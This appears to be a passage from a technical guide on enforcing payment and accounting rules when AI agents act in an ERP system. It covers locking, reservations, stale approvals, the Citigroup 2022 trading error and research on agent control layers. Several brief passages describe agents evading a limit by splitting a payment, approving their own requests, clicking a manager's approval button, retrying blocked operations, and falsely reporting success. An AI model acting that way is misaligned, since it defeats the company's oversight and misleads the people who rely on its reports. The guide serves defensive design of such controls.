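VALUES ('P-0902', 'maintenance', 1000, '2026-04');
COMMIT;
```

This works even if no row holds the total. The database makes one of the two transactions fail with error 40001, and the program then has to repeat the whole transaction, including the rule check. If it repeats only the insert, it commits the payment based on the old decision. Every program that adds payments has to use this isolation level, or the database can miss conflicts.

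A row lock makes the second agent wait before it reads:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT spent, monthly_limit FROM budgets
WHERE department = 'maintenance' FOR UPDATE;
-- apply the rule, then update the budget and insert the payment
COMMIT;
```

Crunchy Data's *Explicit Locking*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that `FOR UPDATE` stops other transactions from locking, changing or deleting the row until the current transaction ends. Other transactions can still read the row, so a program that leaves out `FOR UPDATE` can read €9,000 and base its decision on that amount.

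A reservation sets the money aside before the payment is ready to commit:

```
UPDATE budgets
SET reserved = reserved + 1000
WHERE department = 'maintenance'
  AND spent + reserved + 1000 <= monthly_limit;
```

In the same transaction, the program records which payment holds the reservation and when it expires. When the payment commits, the program moves the €1,000 from `reserved` to `spent`. If the payment fails or someone rejects it, the program releases the reservation.

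| Remedy | What it blocks or delays needlessly |
|---|---|
| Conditional write | Almost nothing; the second payment waits for the first transaction to finish |
| Version check | Any write that follows a harmless change to the row, such as a corrected department name |
| Serializable transaction | Some transactions that the database could have accepted; they have to run again |
| Row lock | Every other change to the row while the transaction is open, even a €5 payment that would fit |
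| Reservation | Payments that would have fitted if the reserved payment is later rejected |

For a budget or a monthly limit, the conditional write is usually the best choice, but it needs a stored total. Without one, two transactions at the default isolation level can each sum the payments table, get €9,000, and insert a new payment. Neither has to wait for the other because they don't update a shared row.

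### MasuGate

Rules written into transactions by hand are hard to review and change. Peng and Wu's MasuGate, a research prototype in Python and PostgreSQL, keeps the rules in separate files. For each rule and each operation, a developer declares which facts it reads or changes, for example `team-budget:maintenance`. MasuGate locks those facts, evaluates the rules, commits the operation, and then releases the locks. Payments from different budgets can proceed at the same time.

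Peng and Wu tested this with scripts instead of live agents. In the most crowded test, 256 transfers competed for one budget with room for 50. When the program looked up the spending and passed it to the rules with the request, an average of 79.4 transfers committed with a simple check and 80.8 with Cedar over five runs. A single lock on the whole system, a hand-written transaction and MasuGate each let exactly 50 through. Cedar evaluated its rules correctly, but the spending figures it received were out of date by the time the transfers committed.

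Another test simulated purchasing with 256 workflows, in which half of the work concentrated on the same team and the same item. Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with two toolkits for controlling agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent:

| System | Purchases committed | Of these, valid |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate | 70.6 | 70.6 |

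Microsoft's toolkit checks and updates its own counter of each agent's daily costs in one step, and that limit held in every run. The toolkit failed on team budgets and stock, which were in a database outside its control. A company that buys a tool with a built-in spending limit should therefore ask which system keeps the total. The error rates depend on how Peng and Wu concentrated the work, so they can't be used to predict how often real purchases would collide.

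Locking only the relevant facts is worthwhile if the protected work takes time. With 32 clients and 16 budgets, a single global lock was slightly faster than MasuGate when the work was instantaneous. When the work took 10 milliseconds, throughput was 52.7 operations a second with the global lock and 86.4 with MasuGate.

Peng and Wu prove that MasuGate satisfies policy-state serializability under several assumptions:

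- Every change to the relevant facts goes through MasuGate. A script that edits the budget table directly voids the guarantee.
- The developers have declared every fact that a rule or an operation depends on. MasuGate protects only the declared facts.
- The code that connects MasuGate to the records returns correct values, never lets two operations use the same reservation, and doesn't carry out a retry twice.
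- Rules are short expressions without loops or calls to other programs, so that MasuGate can work out what they read.

The second assumption is the hardest to test, because a missing declaration causes no error until two operations collide.

### Harmful and harmless changes

A check that stops a payment after every change to the records is safe but creates extra work for the accounts department. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured both the unsafe writes that different checks allow and the safe writes they block. They tested the checks on 16 computer infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting an access right. In one example, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and is at version 17. Before the agent releases the snapshot for use, another program either records a failed validation or updates an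 audit field. Either change raises the version to 18, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe.

In the main PostgreSQL test, scripts proposed the operations, and the other program made its change between the check and the write. Each method made 3,520 decisions, of which 1,600 involved a harmful change, 1,600 a harmless one and 320 no change.

| Method | Unsafe writes after harmful changes | False blocks after harmless changes |
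|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 100% | 0% |
| Block if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Block if the row's version has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Conditional write | 0% | 0% |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% |
| Approval check in another system, then conditional write | 20% | 0% |

The separate check was no better than no check, because the change always came after the check. In the last row, all the unsafe writes followed a revocation that came between the approval check and the write. The row lock avoided unsafe writes by making the other program wait until the agent had finished. At Marlow, a manager who tried to revoke an approval during the payment transaction would wait a fraction of a second and then find that the payment had been released.

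The version check can fail if the agent supplies the version number. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 operations proposed by three small language models, and 4.9% of the decisions led to an unsafe write. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals. If it reads version 17 but reports 18, and a harmful change then raises the row to 18, the check passes. Phi-4-mini's unsafe rate was 14.7%, compared with 0.1% and 1.1% for two larger models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B. When the software that served the read recorded the number instead, the rate was zero for every model, so there is no reason to ask the agent for it.

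### Conditions that the rule leaves out

A conditional write protects only against changes to the facts it tests. Zheng and colleagues tried five harmful changes that their conditions didn't cover:

- Another program released a newer snapshot.
- The approval for an access right expired.
- A new job started to depend on a file that the agent was about to delete.
- The computing quota ran out.
- Someone else began to replace the same password or key.

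The conditional write let the operation through in all 20 trials of each case. The version check stopped the three cases in which the change affected the row, but missed the new dependency and the exhausted quota, which were in other tables. So a version check can catch a problem that nobody thought to write a rule for, if it appears in the same row. Marlow could combine the two by having the engine rerun all its rules when the version has changed, instead of rejecting the payment. This would avoid most false blocks, but it would not catch a problem that no rule covers, so Marlow might prefer to hold large payments instead.

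Reading an old copy of a fact is as bad as leaving the fact out of the check. In an experiment where the conditional write took its permissions from a cache that updated only occasionally, the write let through every operation whose permission had just been withdrawn. A rule engine that keeps approvals in memory for speed has the same problem.

Adding a condition to an SQL command may not be enough when the condition depends on another table. A file is safe to delete only if no job refers to it, so Zheng and colleagues added a search of the table of references to the delete command. This stopped every deletion when the reference was already committed. But when another program was still adding the reference as the command started, the command deleted the file in all 100 trials, because the search used data from before the reference was committed. The fix was for both programs to lock the file's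 row first, and for the deleting program to search for references in a new command after getting the lock. No unsafe deletions then occurred in 100 trials, and the median time rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

Accountants face the same problem at the end of the month. Marlow posts entries only in an open period, and the closing program adds up March's entries and then closes March. If the agent checks that March is open and posts a bill while the closing program is adding up, the bill ends up in a closed month whose totals don't include it. A lock on the period's row prevents this:

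```
BEGIN;
SELECT status FROM periods
WHERE id = '2026-03' FOR SHARE;
-- continue only if the status is 'open'
INSERT INTO entries (id, period, account, amount)
VALUES ('E-5120', '2026-03', 'stock', 18400);
-- insert the matching credit line as well
COMMIT;
```

`FOR SHARE` lets many postings hold the lock at the same time but makes the closing program wait for them. The closing program has to change the status first and add up the entries in a later command. A posting that arrives during the closing waits and then reads the status as "closed".

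### When timing is left to chance

The results so far come from tests that forced a change at the worst possible moment. Zheng and colleagues also ran the PostgreSQL test with random timing and up to 16 programs each making 20 changes a second. In one of the busiest settings, agents that paused for 0.3 seconds and then wrote without any check made an unsafe write in 66.0% of 400 attempts. With a separate check just before the write, the highest rate in any setting was 0.2% (one unsafe write in 400 attempts). When the approval check ran in another system, the highest rate was 0.5% (two in 400).

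The separate check did so well because it ran after the agent's pause, which left less than a millisecond for anything to change. If a company can't modify its ERP system's transactions, checking again at the last moment is a simple way to remove most of the risk. This is less effective for a payment run, where many payments draw on one budget at the same time, as in Peng and Wu's test with 256 transfers. It also doesn't protect against changes after the payment has left the ERP system.

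The conditional write took a median of 0.28 milliseconds under the heaviest load, so speed is no reason to avoid it when the company can use one. As harmless changes rose from 10% to 70% of all changes, the version check's false blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts. At 70%, the version check completed 33.5% of attempts safely, compared with 77.8% for the conditional write.

### Approvals that go stale

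A hold can make the gap much longer. Suppose the engine holds A's €1,000 payment for the maintenance manager. While she is at lunch, B's payment commits and uses up the budget. When she returns, she approves A's payment based on a screen that still shows €9,000 spent. Her approval is stale because the facts behind it have changed. If the payment goes out without another check, spending reaches €11,000.

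Peng and Wu compared four ways of keeping a check valid until the operation commits. In their test, one payment waited one second for a simulated approval while a competing payment tried to use the same budget and 16 others used different budgets.

| Method | Other payments committed during the wait | Competing payment | Approved payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the whole system | 0 of 16 | Waits | Commits |
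| Check again after approval | 16 of 16 | Commits | Denied |
| Lock only this budget | 16 of 16 | Waits about a second, then fails | Commits |
| Reserve the money | 16 of 16 | Fails at once | Commits |

Checking again prevents the overspend, but the manager's approval is wasted if the second check blocks the payment. In a larger test, every approval that relied on a second check failed because Peng and Wu had included competing payments for the same budgets. Reservations preserved every approval, but with 64 teams, only 12.4% of the unrelated payments finished during the one-second wait. Peng and Wu attribute this to congestion in the prototype.

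At Marlow, a manager may take an afternoon to answer a request, which is far too long to hold a database lock. A reservation is the practical choice for budgets, and it needs an expiry time so that a forgotten request doesn't block the money for the rest of the month. The program that commits the payment should check the expiry against the database server's clock and mark the reservation as used in the same transaction.

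A reservation protects an amount, but other facts can change too. Suppose the manager approves €18,400 for Norwood, and an hour later a clerk changes Norwood's bank account in the supplier file. If the payment takes its account number from that file, both rules still pass when the engine runs them again, because the invoice has an approval and the account matches the file. But the manager approved a payment to a different account. The approval record should therefore include at least the amount and account number she saw, and the engine should compare them with the payment just before committing it.

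*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) bases its design on this idea. It distinguishes an approval, which records someone's decision, from an allowance, which permits the action to proceed now. The allowance depends on the facts behind the approval. In the paper's example, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 and approves one for $4,800. A new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. The approval stays in the log, but the allowance ends, and the system holds the payment for a senior reviewer. If a relevant fact changes and then changes back, the old allowance stays invalid.

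Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases without a language model. In 15 of them, a later change invalidated an approval. Their system held the payment or other action in 14 of those cases. In the other, the change came after the system had sent the action but before it took effect, so the system had to compensate for the result. The comparison method acted on all 15 outdated approvals, but it was designed never to check again, so it was very easy to beat. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning the rules before each action could catch many of the same changes. Two of them use runctrl.ai email addresses, so they may have a commercial interest in the approach.

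The design also sends more actions to human reviewers, 14 out of 43 instead of 5. One legitimate action had to wait because its amount had changed, although the new amount was within the same limit. In a separate set of five cases full of irrelevant events, a version that treated every change as relevant reran the rules 74 times and cancelled five valid allowances. The version that tracked only the facts used in the decision cancelled none. The researchers listed those facts themselves, and if a company leaves one out of its own list, an outdated approval will pass.

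The guarantee has four assumptions. All the actions it covers must go through the system. Every relevant change, including an expiry, must reach the system's log before the action. The log and the old versions of the rules must not change. No new event may arrive between the last check and the action going out. This last assumption is hard to meet if one system stores approvals and another makes payments. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* proposes that the approval system issue an expiring, single-use reservation for exactly one action. The system that carries out the action would then use up the reservation in the same step as its write.

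### Payments outside the database

A bank can't take part in Marlow's database transaction. If Marlow sends a payment and its server crashes before saving the result, the records won't show the payment and another agent may send it again. If Marlow instead records the payment as sent and crashes before sending it, Norwood may never get its money.

The usual solution is an outbox, a table of messages that the company has decided to send. Marlow writes the payment to the outbox in the same transaction that reserves the budget, so either both are saved or neither is:

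```
BEGIN;
UPDATE budgets
SET reserved = reserved + 1000
WHERE department = 'maintenance'
  AND spent + reserved + 1000 <= monthly_limit;
-- continue only if this changed one row
INSERT INTO outbox (payment, amount, key, status)
VALUES ('P-0902', 1000, 'P-0902-1', 'ready');
COMMIT;
```

A separate program, the sender, then does the rest:

1. It picks up the payment, runs the rules again and marks the row "sending". For this run, it leaves the payment's own reservation out of the total, since it would otherwise count the €1,000 twice.
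2. It sends the payment to the bank with the idempotency key.
3. If the bank accepts the payment, the sender marks it "sent" and moves the €1,000 from reserved to spent.
4. If the bank rejects it for good, the sender marks it "failed" and releases the reservation.
5. If no answer arrives, the sender marks it "unknown", keeps the reservation and looks up the payment at the bank.

The first step matters because a payment may sit in the outbox overnight. If a manager revokes the approval during that time, nothing in the earlier transaction would stop the payment. If the sender crashes after the second step, it finds the row still marked "sending" when it restarts and has to treat the payment's status as unknown.

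Releasing the reservation after a timeout can recreate the original overspend. Agent B could spend the released €1,000 that afternoon, and the next morning's bank statement could show that A's payment went through after all. Keeping the reservation may delay a legitimate payment for a day, but that is usually the smaller problem.

Peng and Wu outline a similar procedure for outside systems but leave designing and testing it for MasuGate to future work. Bhadane and colleagues also limit their guarantee to the moment the action goes out. They point out that with the weakest outside systems, a company discovers a duplicate caused by a retry only when it compares records.

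A rule engine with its own database has the same problem with the ERP system. It may reserve the budget in its own table and then send a bill to the ERP system for posting. If the reply is lost, the engine has no record of whether the bill was posted. It needs an outbox for postings too, unless the ERP system can test the rule and write the entry in one transaction.

Marlow should also compare the outbox with the bank statement every day. A payment marked "sent" that never appears on the statement may have failed at the bank. A payment on the statement that isn't in the outbox reached the bank by a write path that bypasses the check.

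## What to do when a rule fires

A rule can fire when the agent submits a payment, or the next morning when the sender runs the rules again before contacting the bank. Either way, the company must decide beforehand what happens to the payment. The engine can block it, hold it for a person, or warn, which means letting the payment through and sending someone a message.

### Choosing between block, hold and warn

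The choice depends on how likely a flagged operation is to be wrong, how much money is at stake, and how much of a loss the company could undo. Compared with letting the operation through, a hold is worthwhile if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the flagged operation is wrong, L is the money the company would lose for good, and c is the cost of the review, including the delay to legitimate operations.

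Suppose one in ten near matches at Marlow is a real duplicate, Marlow recovers half of any duplicate payment, and a review costs €10 of a clerk's time. For a second bill of €18,400, the expected loss p × L is 0.1 × €9,200 = €920, far more than the cost of a review, so Marlow should hold the bill. For a €90 box of gloves, p × L is only €4.50, so a warning is enough. L depends on how easily the operation can be reversed. It is usually small for a wrong posting but may be the whole amount for a payment to a fraudster.

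Blocking makes sense when an operation is almost certainly wrong, as with an entry whose debits and credits differ, because a reviewer could only delay the rejection or release the entry by mistake. It also makes sense when the possible loss is so large that preventing it shouldn't depend on one reviewer's attention, even if the block sometimes stops a legitimate payment. If an operation is only missing an approval, it makes sense to hold it, because a manager can still approve it.

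| What the rule finds | Is it certainly a violation? | Loss if it goes through | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debits and credits differ | Yes | A ledger that doesn't balance | Block |
| The account isn't the one on the supplier's file | Yes | Up to the whole payment | Block |
| The agent's payment is above €50,000 | Yes | Large | Block; an employee can make the payment |
| A payment above €10,000 has no approval | Yes, but a manager can fix it | Up to the whole payment | Hold |
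| The bill resembles an earlier one | No | A second payment, partly recoverable | Hold; warn if the amount is small |
| A draft bill has no cost centre | Yes | Almost none while it is a draft | Warn |

A warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time. If it arrives with a success message, the agent has already committed the operation. Some software asks for confirmation first, which an agent can give by repeating the call with an argument such as `override_warnings: true`. This leaves the decision with whoever made the mistake, as the warnings did in a trading accident at Citigroup.

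### Citigroup's basket trade of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The trader had typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars, and each unit cost about $7,684.

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm, the screen would normally have displayed the basket's value at that price. But the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The trader saw −58,000,000, mistook it for the expected figure and continued. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

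The order then passed through these controls:

| Control | What happened | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard limits per order ($2bn or 200 million shares) | The system cancelled 58 orders | 291 | $196bn |
| Soft limits | The trader overrode all the warnings | 291 | $196bn |
| Final confirmation, showing the total | The trader clicked "OK" | 291 | $196bn |
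| Entry checks in the trading system | The system refused 7 orders | 284 | $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | The system suspended 242 orders | 42 | $24.6bn |
| The trader's cancellation after 14 minutes | Citigroup had already sold $1.4bn of shares | 0 | 0 |

The trading algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, so only a small part of the basket reached the exchanges. European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the other regulator fined it £33.9 million.

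The second regulator's account, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), explains why the warnings were ineffective. A single window listed 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks, but displayed only 18 at a time. The trader could override every soft warning with one click, without scrolling. The warning for the $100 million soft limit on the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount because of the missing market data.

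The hard limits were ineffective because they applied to each order separately. The limit was $2 billion per order, about 35 times the value of the entire basket the trader had intended. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. Since 2013, the firm's New York desk had also had a hard limit on the total value of a basket. That limit, set at $4 billion in 2022, would have cancelled the whole basket. London added the same limit eleven days after the accident and cut its limit per order to $250 million.

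Hard limits have to be high enough not to stop legitimate business, so they catch only extreme errors. A limit of $4 billion still permits a trade 69 times as large as the intended one. Below the hard limits, a company needs a rule that holds an operation until someone other than the requester approves or rejects it.

Marlow's payment runs could fail in the same way as Citigroup's basket of orders. A run of 300 invoices for €9,000 each totals €2.7 million without any payment reaching the €10,000 limit, so the run needs a limit on its total. Marlow should also hold the whole run if several payments in it are blocked. Citigroup's system cancelled the 58 orders that broke a hard limit and let the others continue, although 58 impossible orders in one basket were strong evidence that the whole basket was wrong.

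### What US law requires before an order is sent

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires controls that reject any order that would exceed a credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders outside sensible price or size limits, individually or over a short period, or that "indicate duplicative orders".

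In the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the agency's staff interpret the rule as covering orders from both people and computers. If any electronic system helps to execute an order, the check must be automatic and must run before the order reaches the exchange. When some brokers asked whether they could send a faulty order and immediately cancel it, the staff said no, because the exchange might execute it first. By the same reasoning, a program that cancels bad payments after they reach the bank can't replace a check before they are released.

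The rule doesn't bind a company like Marlow, and the quoted passage doesn't define a duplicate. FINRA, which supervises brokers, acknowledges in *Market Access Controls* that stopping duplicates without unduly restricting trading is hard. Two identical orders a second apart may both be intentional, and so may two equal bills from Norwood.

A limit that stops too much legitimate work creates pressure to raise it. SEC staff allow a broker to change a credit or capital limit after it has stopped an order, provided the broker follows its supervisory procedures and records the reasons. At Citigroup's London firm, equity derivatives traders changed one limit on order size 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. When markets became volatile in March 2020, the firm also raised its threshold for suspending trading in a share from a 5% price move to 15%, and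 nobody reviewed that change until after the accident two years later. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends a process that returns temporarily raised limits to their original values. Marlow's table of thresholds could do this by including an end date for every temporary change.

### What to tell the agent

When a check blocks an operation, the agent decides what to do next based on the message it receives. Zheng and colleagues tested how the message's wording affects that decision, using their simulated infrastructure operations and four small open models. In each case, a harmful change had made the operation unsafe, and the check had blocked it. The models then received one of four notices and could retry the operation, although no retry was safe.

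| What the notice contained | Unsafe retries, all four models | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% | 96.5% | 26.9% |
| The version has changed, with the current record | 26.6% | 86.7% | 1.2% |
| A precondition failed, with the current record | 5.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Which condition failed, with its current value | 1.6% | 4.6% | 0.0% |

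The percentages in the second column are shares of 1,839 blocks. Better messages reduced wasted attempts but didn't make the check safer, because it would have stopped the retries too. Most of the improvement came from telling the agent the current state and that a precondition had failed. Naming the condition reduced retries by another 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest meaningful difference. Larger models may need less help. The experiment didn't test whether a clear notice discourages useful retries, because it included no operation that the agent could have corrected.

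For the Norwood payment, a message based on these results could look like this:

```
result:     hold
operation:  release_payment, invoice NC-4471, €18,400
condition:  a manager must approve payments above €10,000
found:      no approval for this invoice (1 April, 09:14)
next step:  the finance manager has the request; do not resubmit
```

The last line is needed because the right reaction depends on the case. If a hold blocks a payment, the agent should leave the payment alone and continue with other work. If a bill has the wrong order number, the agent should correct it and resubmit the bill. If a payment exceeds the agent's €50,000 limit, the agent should stop and tell the clerk who assigned the task. The engine should also notify the clerk directly, since the agents in the Odoo case study almost always reported success.

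A detailed message can also help an agent evade the rule. After reading the message above, an agent might split the payment into two instalments of €9,200, neither of which needs approval. European payment law prohibits similar detail when someone fails to authenticate a payment: the payer must not be able to find out which element was wrong, such as the password or the device, because this would help a thief guess the rest.

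Secrecy is less useful for company policy, which employees know and the agent's prompt probably contains. It is better to write the rule so that knowing it doesn't help anyone get around it, for example by applying the €10,000 limit to the total Marlow pays on one invoice. Messages to the agent should still leave out thresholds for fraud screening.

### Limiting retries

Even with good rejection messages, an agent may keep retrying a blocked operation until someone stops it. The engine should therefore limit the number of blocked attempts. It should count them per invoice or other obligation, because otherwise an agent could reset the count by changing the amount by a cent or opening a new session. A retry after a lost reply carries the same idempotency key as the original attempt and shouldn't count.

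The European rules on payment authentication offer a model. They allow at most five failed attempts in a row within a given period, after which the bank must block access temporarily or permanently. The bank must alert the payer before making a block permanent and provide a secure way to regain access.

Marlow could set the limit at three blocks per invoice, then give the invoice to a clerk and refuse further attempts by the agent. Three is a guess, and Marlow should adjust it once it can see from the log how often agents succeed on the second or third attempt. A separate limit, such as 20 blocks an hour across all invoices, can suspend the agent when the problem extends beyond one invoice.

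### Binding an approval to one payment

When the finance manager approves the Norwood payment, her approval should be valid for that payment only. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) requires something similar, called dynamic linking, for many online payments. When a payer has to authenticate a remote electronic payment, the bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication produces a code that is specific to that amount and payee and works only once. Any change to either makes the code invalid.

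Marlow's bank may not have to apply this rule, because the regulation allows exemptions for dedicated corporate payment systems that are at least as secure. The details may also change. According to HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook*, EU negotiators agreed on a new payment services regulation in November 2025, and it will apply 21 months after it enters into force.

For Marlow's purposes, the regulation doesn't go far enough. The European Banking Authority says that it doesn't specify how to identify the payee, and that the code need not depend on any part of the bank account number if it meets the other requirements. An approval built that way could remain valid after a change to Norwood's account number, so Marlow should bind it to the account as well:

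1. The engine takes the invoice number, supplier, account, amount and currency from the instruction that will go to the bank and puts them in a fixed order.
2. It computes a digest of these fields, a short string that changes if any character in them changes.
3. The approval screen shows the manager the same fields, not a summary by the agent.
4. She approves under her own login, and the system stores the digest with her name, the time and an expiry time.
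5. Just before sending the payment, the sender computes the digest again from the instruction. If the two match, it marks the approval as used and sends the payment.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate version of this method in *Provable Authority*. They are executives of ChainIT, which markets the system, so their paper is better read as a design than as evidence that it works. They point out that the problem is older than agents. For example, two managers may approve a payment file on screen, and the company may later transmit a different one.

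For a batch of payments, the European regulation requires a code specific to the total amount and the payees. If a run pays €18,400 to Norwood and €6,500 to Harbour Estates, and someone swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same. The digest should therefore include every line of the run.

A computer can do this for any number of lines, but a manager can't read every line of a large batch. A batch file might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority. The approval screen can highlight lines that deserve attention, such as the largest payments and any account that has changed since the last run.

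### Who may approve

An agent's approval of its own payment request doesn't count, because an approval is supposed to be a second judgement, and an email that misled the agent into requesting the payment can also mislead it into approving it. Blackburn and colleagues also argue that an agent has only the authority a person has delegated to it within set limits, so a payment outside those limits needs approval from a person whose authority doesn't come from the agent.

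A second agent isn't a good substitute for the manager's approval, especially if it uses the same model and reads the same documents. The clerk who told the agent to pay shouldn't approve the payment either, since she is in effect the requester. The manager also has to approve from a login and device that the agent can't use, because an agent working in the manager's browser may be able to click the approval button itself.

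Some payments can go through without a new approval. The European regulation lets banks skip strong authentication for payments to payees on the payer's list of trusted beneficiaries, but requires it whenever the payer changes the list. For a series of equal payments to one payee, it requires authentication only when the payer sets up, changes or starts the series. Marlow can have a manager approve the rent schedule once and then only changes to it, which leaves the manager more time for unusual payments.

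### When the queue gets long

A hold protects the company only if someone examines the operation properly. At Citigroup, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared within six seconds. The team that normally monitored them was on leave, and the desk covering for it usually dealt with orders from outside clients. That desk was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and didn't connect the fall with the alerts on its screen. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 notices about suspended orders. This team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

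The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an earlier accident at the same firm, in May 2018. A client wanted to transfer 3,516,027 shares through a matching purchase and sale. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted it, and an order for 2,000,000 shares went through. They didn't see the rejected sale until the market had closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The alert software didn't show that the orders belonged together or rank alerts by value, so staff worked through the alerts in sequence.

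A company can't use these two accidents at one bank to estimate how often its own reviewers will miss a bad invoice. But the accidents show that reviewers can miss problems in a large queue even when watching for them is their only job, and reviewers in an accounts department have other work as well.

The number of false holds largely determines the length of the queue. Suppose Marlow makes 2,000 payments a month, ten of them violate policy, and the rules stop nine of those ten:

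| Legitimate payments held | Holds per month | Real violations among them | Work at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 109 | 9, or one in 12 | 18 hours |
| 1% | 29 | 9, or almost one in 3 | 5 hours |

A clerk who finds nothing wrong with eleven out of twelve held payments may start to release them without checking them. If reviewers wrongly release a share m of the bad payments, the benefit of a hold falls from p × L to p × (1 − m) × L, or to zero if they release them all. When reviewers release nearly everything that a rule holds, Marlow should make the rule more precise or replace the hold with a warning.

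The queue's design can help the reviewers too:

- Sort items by amount and due date rather than by arrival.
- Group items that belong together, such as two bills for one order or a payment and its refund.
- Show the failed condition next to the records it compares.
- Leave out any button that releases everything at once.
- Name a deputy for each reviewer, and pass an unanswered hold to that person instead of releasing it when time runs out.

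FINRA recommends that firms write down the steps for handling soft blocks, record a reason for every release, and have a supervisor separately review whether the reasons were good enough. Recording reasons takes time, but the records show which rules cause unnecessary holds.

### When the rule engine itself fails

When a rule engine crashes, loses its connection to the ERP system or takes too long to answer, it fails closed if operations have to wait and fails open if they go ahead unchecked. Citigroup's controls did both on the same morning. They failed closed when the trading system refused seven orders because data were missing or markets were closed. They failed open when the soft limit on the basket also had no market data, but the trader could still override its warning. The −1 used in place of the missing price was worse than either, because it made a failure look like a normal result.

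Suppose Marlow's engine stops at 4 p.m. on Tuesday 31 March and restarts at noon the next day. Bills worth €600,000 are waiting to be posted before the March accounts close, and a payment run of €400,000 is due on 1 April.

| | Fail closed | Fail open |
|---|---|---|
| Posting the bills | The close waits, or accountants enter estimates for the missing bills and reverse them in April | March closes on time, but duplicates and other errors may be in the accounts |
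| Releasing the payments | Suppliers wait a day; at 10% a year, interest on the whole run is about €110 | Payments leave unchecked; one duplicate of NC-4471 costs up to €18,400 |

For payments, failing closed is clearly better because one duplicate could lose as much as 168 days of interest on the entire run. Wages and taxes may have deadlines that don't allow a delay, so Marlow needs an emergency procedure in which two authorised employees make those payments at the bank and record them for a later check.

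For postings, the decision is less clear-cut, because they are easy to reverse until the month closes. Marlow could post the bills with an "unchecked" mark and run the rules on them before the close. The payment rules must then block any bill that still has the mark, or an unchecked posting could lead to an unchecked payment. If the engine isn't back in time, the finance manager has to choose between closing late and closing with unchecked bills.

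Often only one source of data is missing, and the engine can hold just the operations whose rules need it. Sometimes a substitute is good enough. FINRA gives the example of using the previous day's closing price when a newer price is unavailable. Similarly, Marlow could use yesterday's exchange rate to check a dollar payment against its euro limit, but it could not substitute anything for a missing approval.

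The program that calls the engine has to fail closed by default, because a crashed engine can't return "block". It should treat a timeout, an error or an unrecognised answer as a refusal. Otherwise, anyone who could crash the engine with a malformed bill could bypass every rule.

When the engine comes back after an outage, it should run the duplicate rules on the whole backlog before releasing any of it. An agent may have submitted the same payment several times during the outage, with a new key each time.

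## Testing the rules and measuring their effect

The length of the review queue and the number of bad payments that get through both depend on how often the rules are wrong. Marlow can measure this error rate before the engine blocks its first payment. It has to count both missed violations and false blocks, because a rule can avoid all missed violations by blocking everything, or all false blocks by allowing everything.

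### Precision, missed violations and false blocks

If "stop" means either a block or a hold, three ratios describe how well a rule works:

```
precision             = violations stopped / all stops
missed-violation rate = violations allowed / all violations
false-block rate      = legitimate operations stopped
                        / all legitimate operations
```

Suppose a company larger than Marlow receives 10,000 invoices in a month, and 100 of them are duplicates. Its duplicate rule catches 90% of the duplicates and stops 0.5% of the genuine invoices:

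| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine invoices | about 50 | about 9,850 | 9,900 |
| Total | about 140 | about 9,860 | 10,000 |

The rule stops about 140 invoices, and roughly 64% of those are duplicates. It misses ten duplicates, which the company pays. The rule stops only one genuine invoice in 200, but genuine invoices outnumber duplicates 99 to 1, so they still make up more than a third of the stops.

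Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The rule decides 99.4% of the invoices correctly, but a rule that allowed everything would score 99%.

Precision also depends heavily on how common violations are. At the rates that Yu and colleagues measured without rules (30.8% of changes in the shop and 66.3% in the airline), a rule with the same 90% catch rate and 0.5% false-block rate would look far better:

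| Share of operations that break the rule | Stops per 10,000 operations | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59 | 15% |
| 1% | 140 | 64% |
| 30.8% | 2,807 | 99% |
| 66.3% | 5,984 | 99.7% |

A company should ask a vendor for the catch rate and the false-block rate, then use them to calculate the precision based on the share of its own operations that violate the rules.

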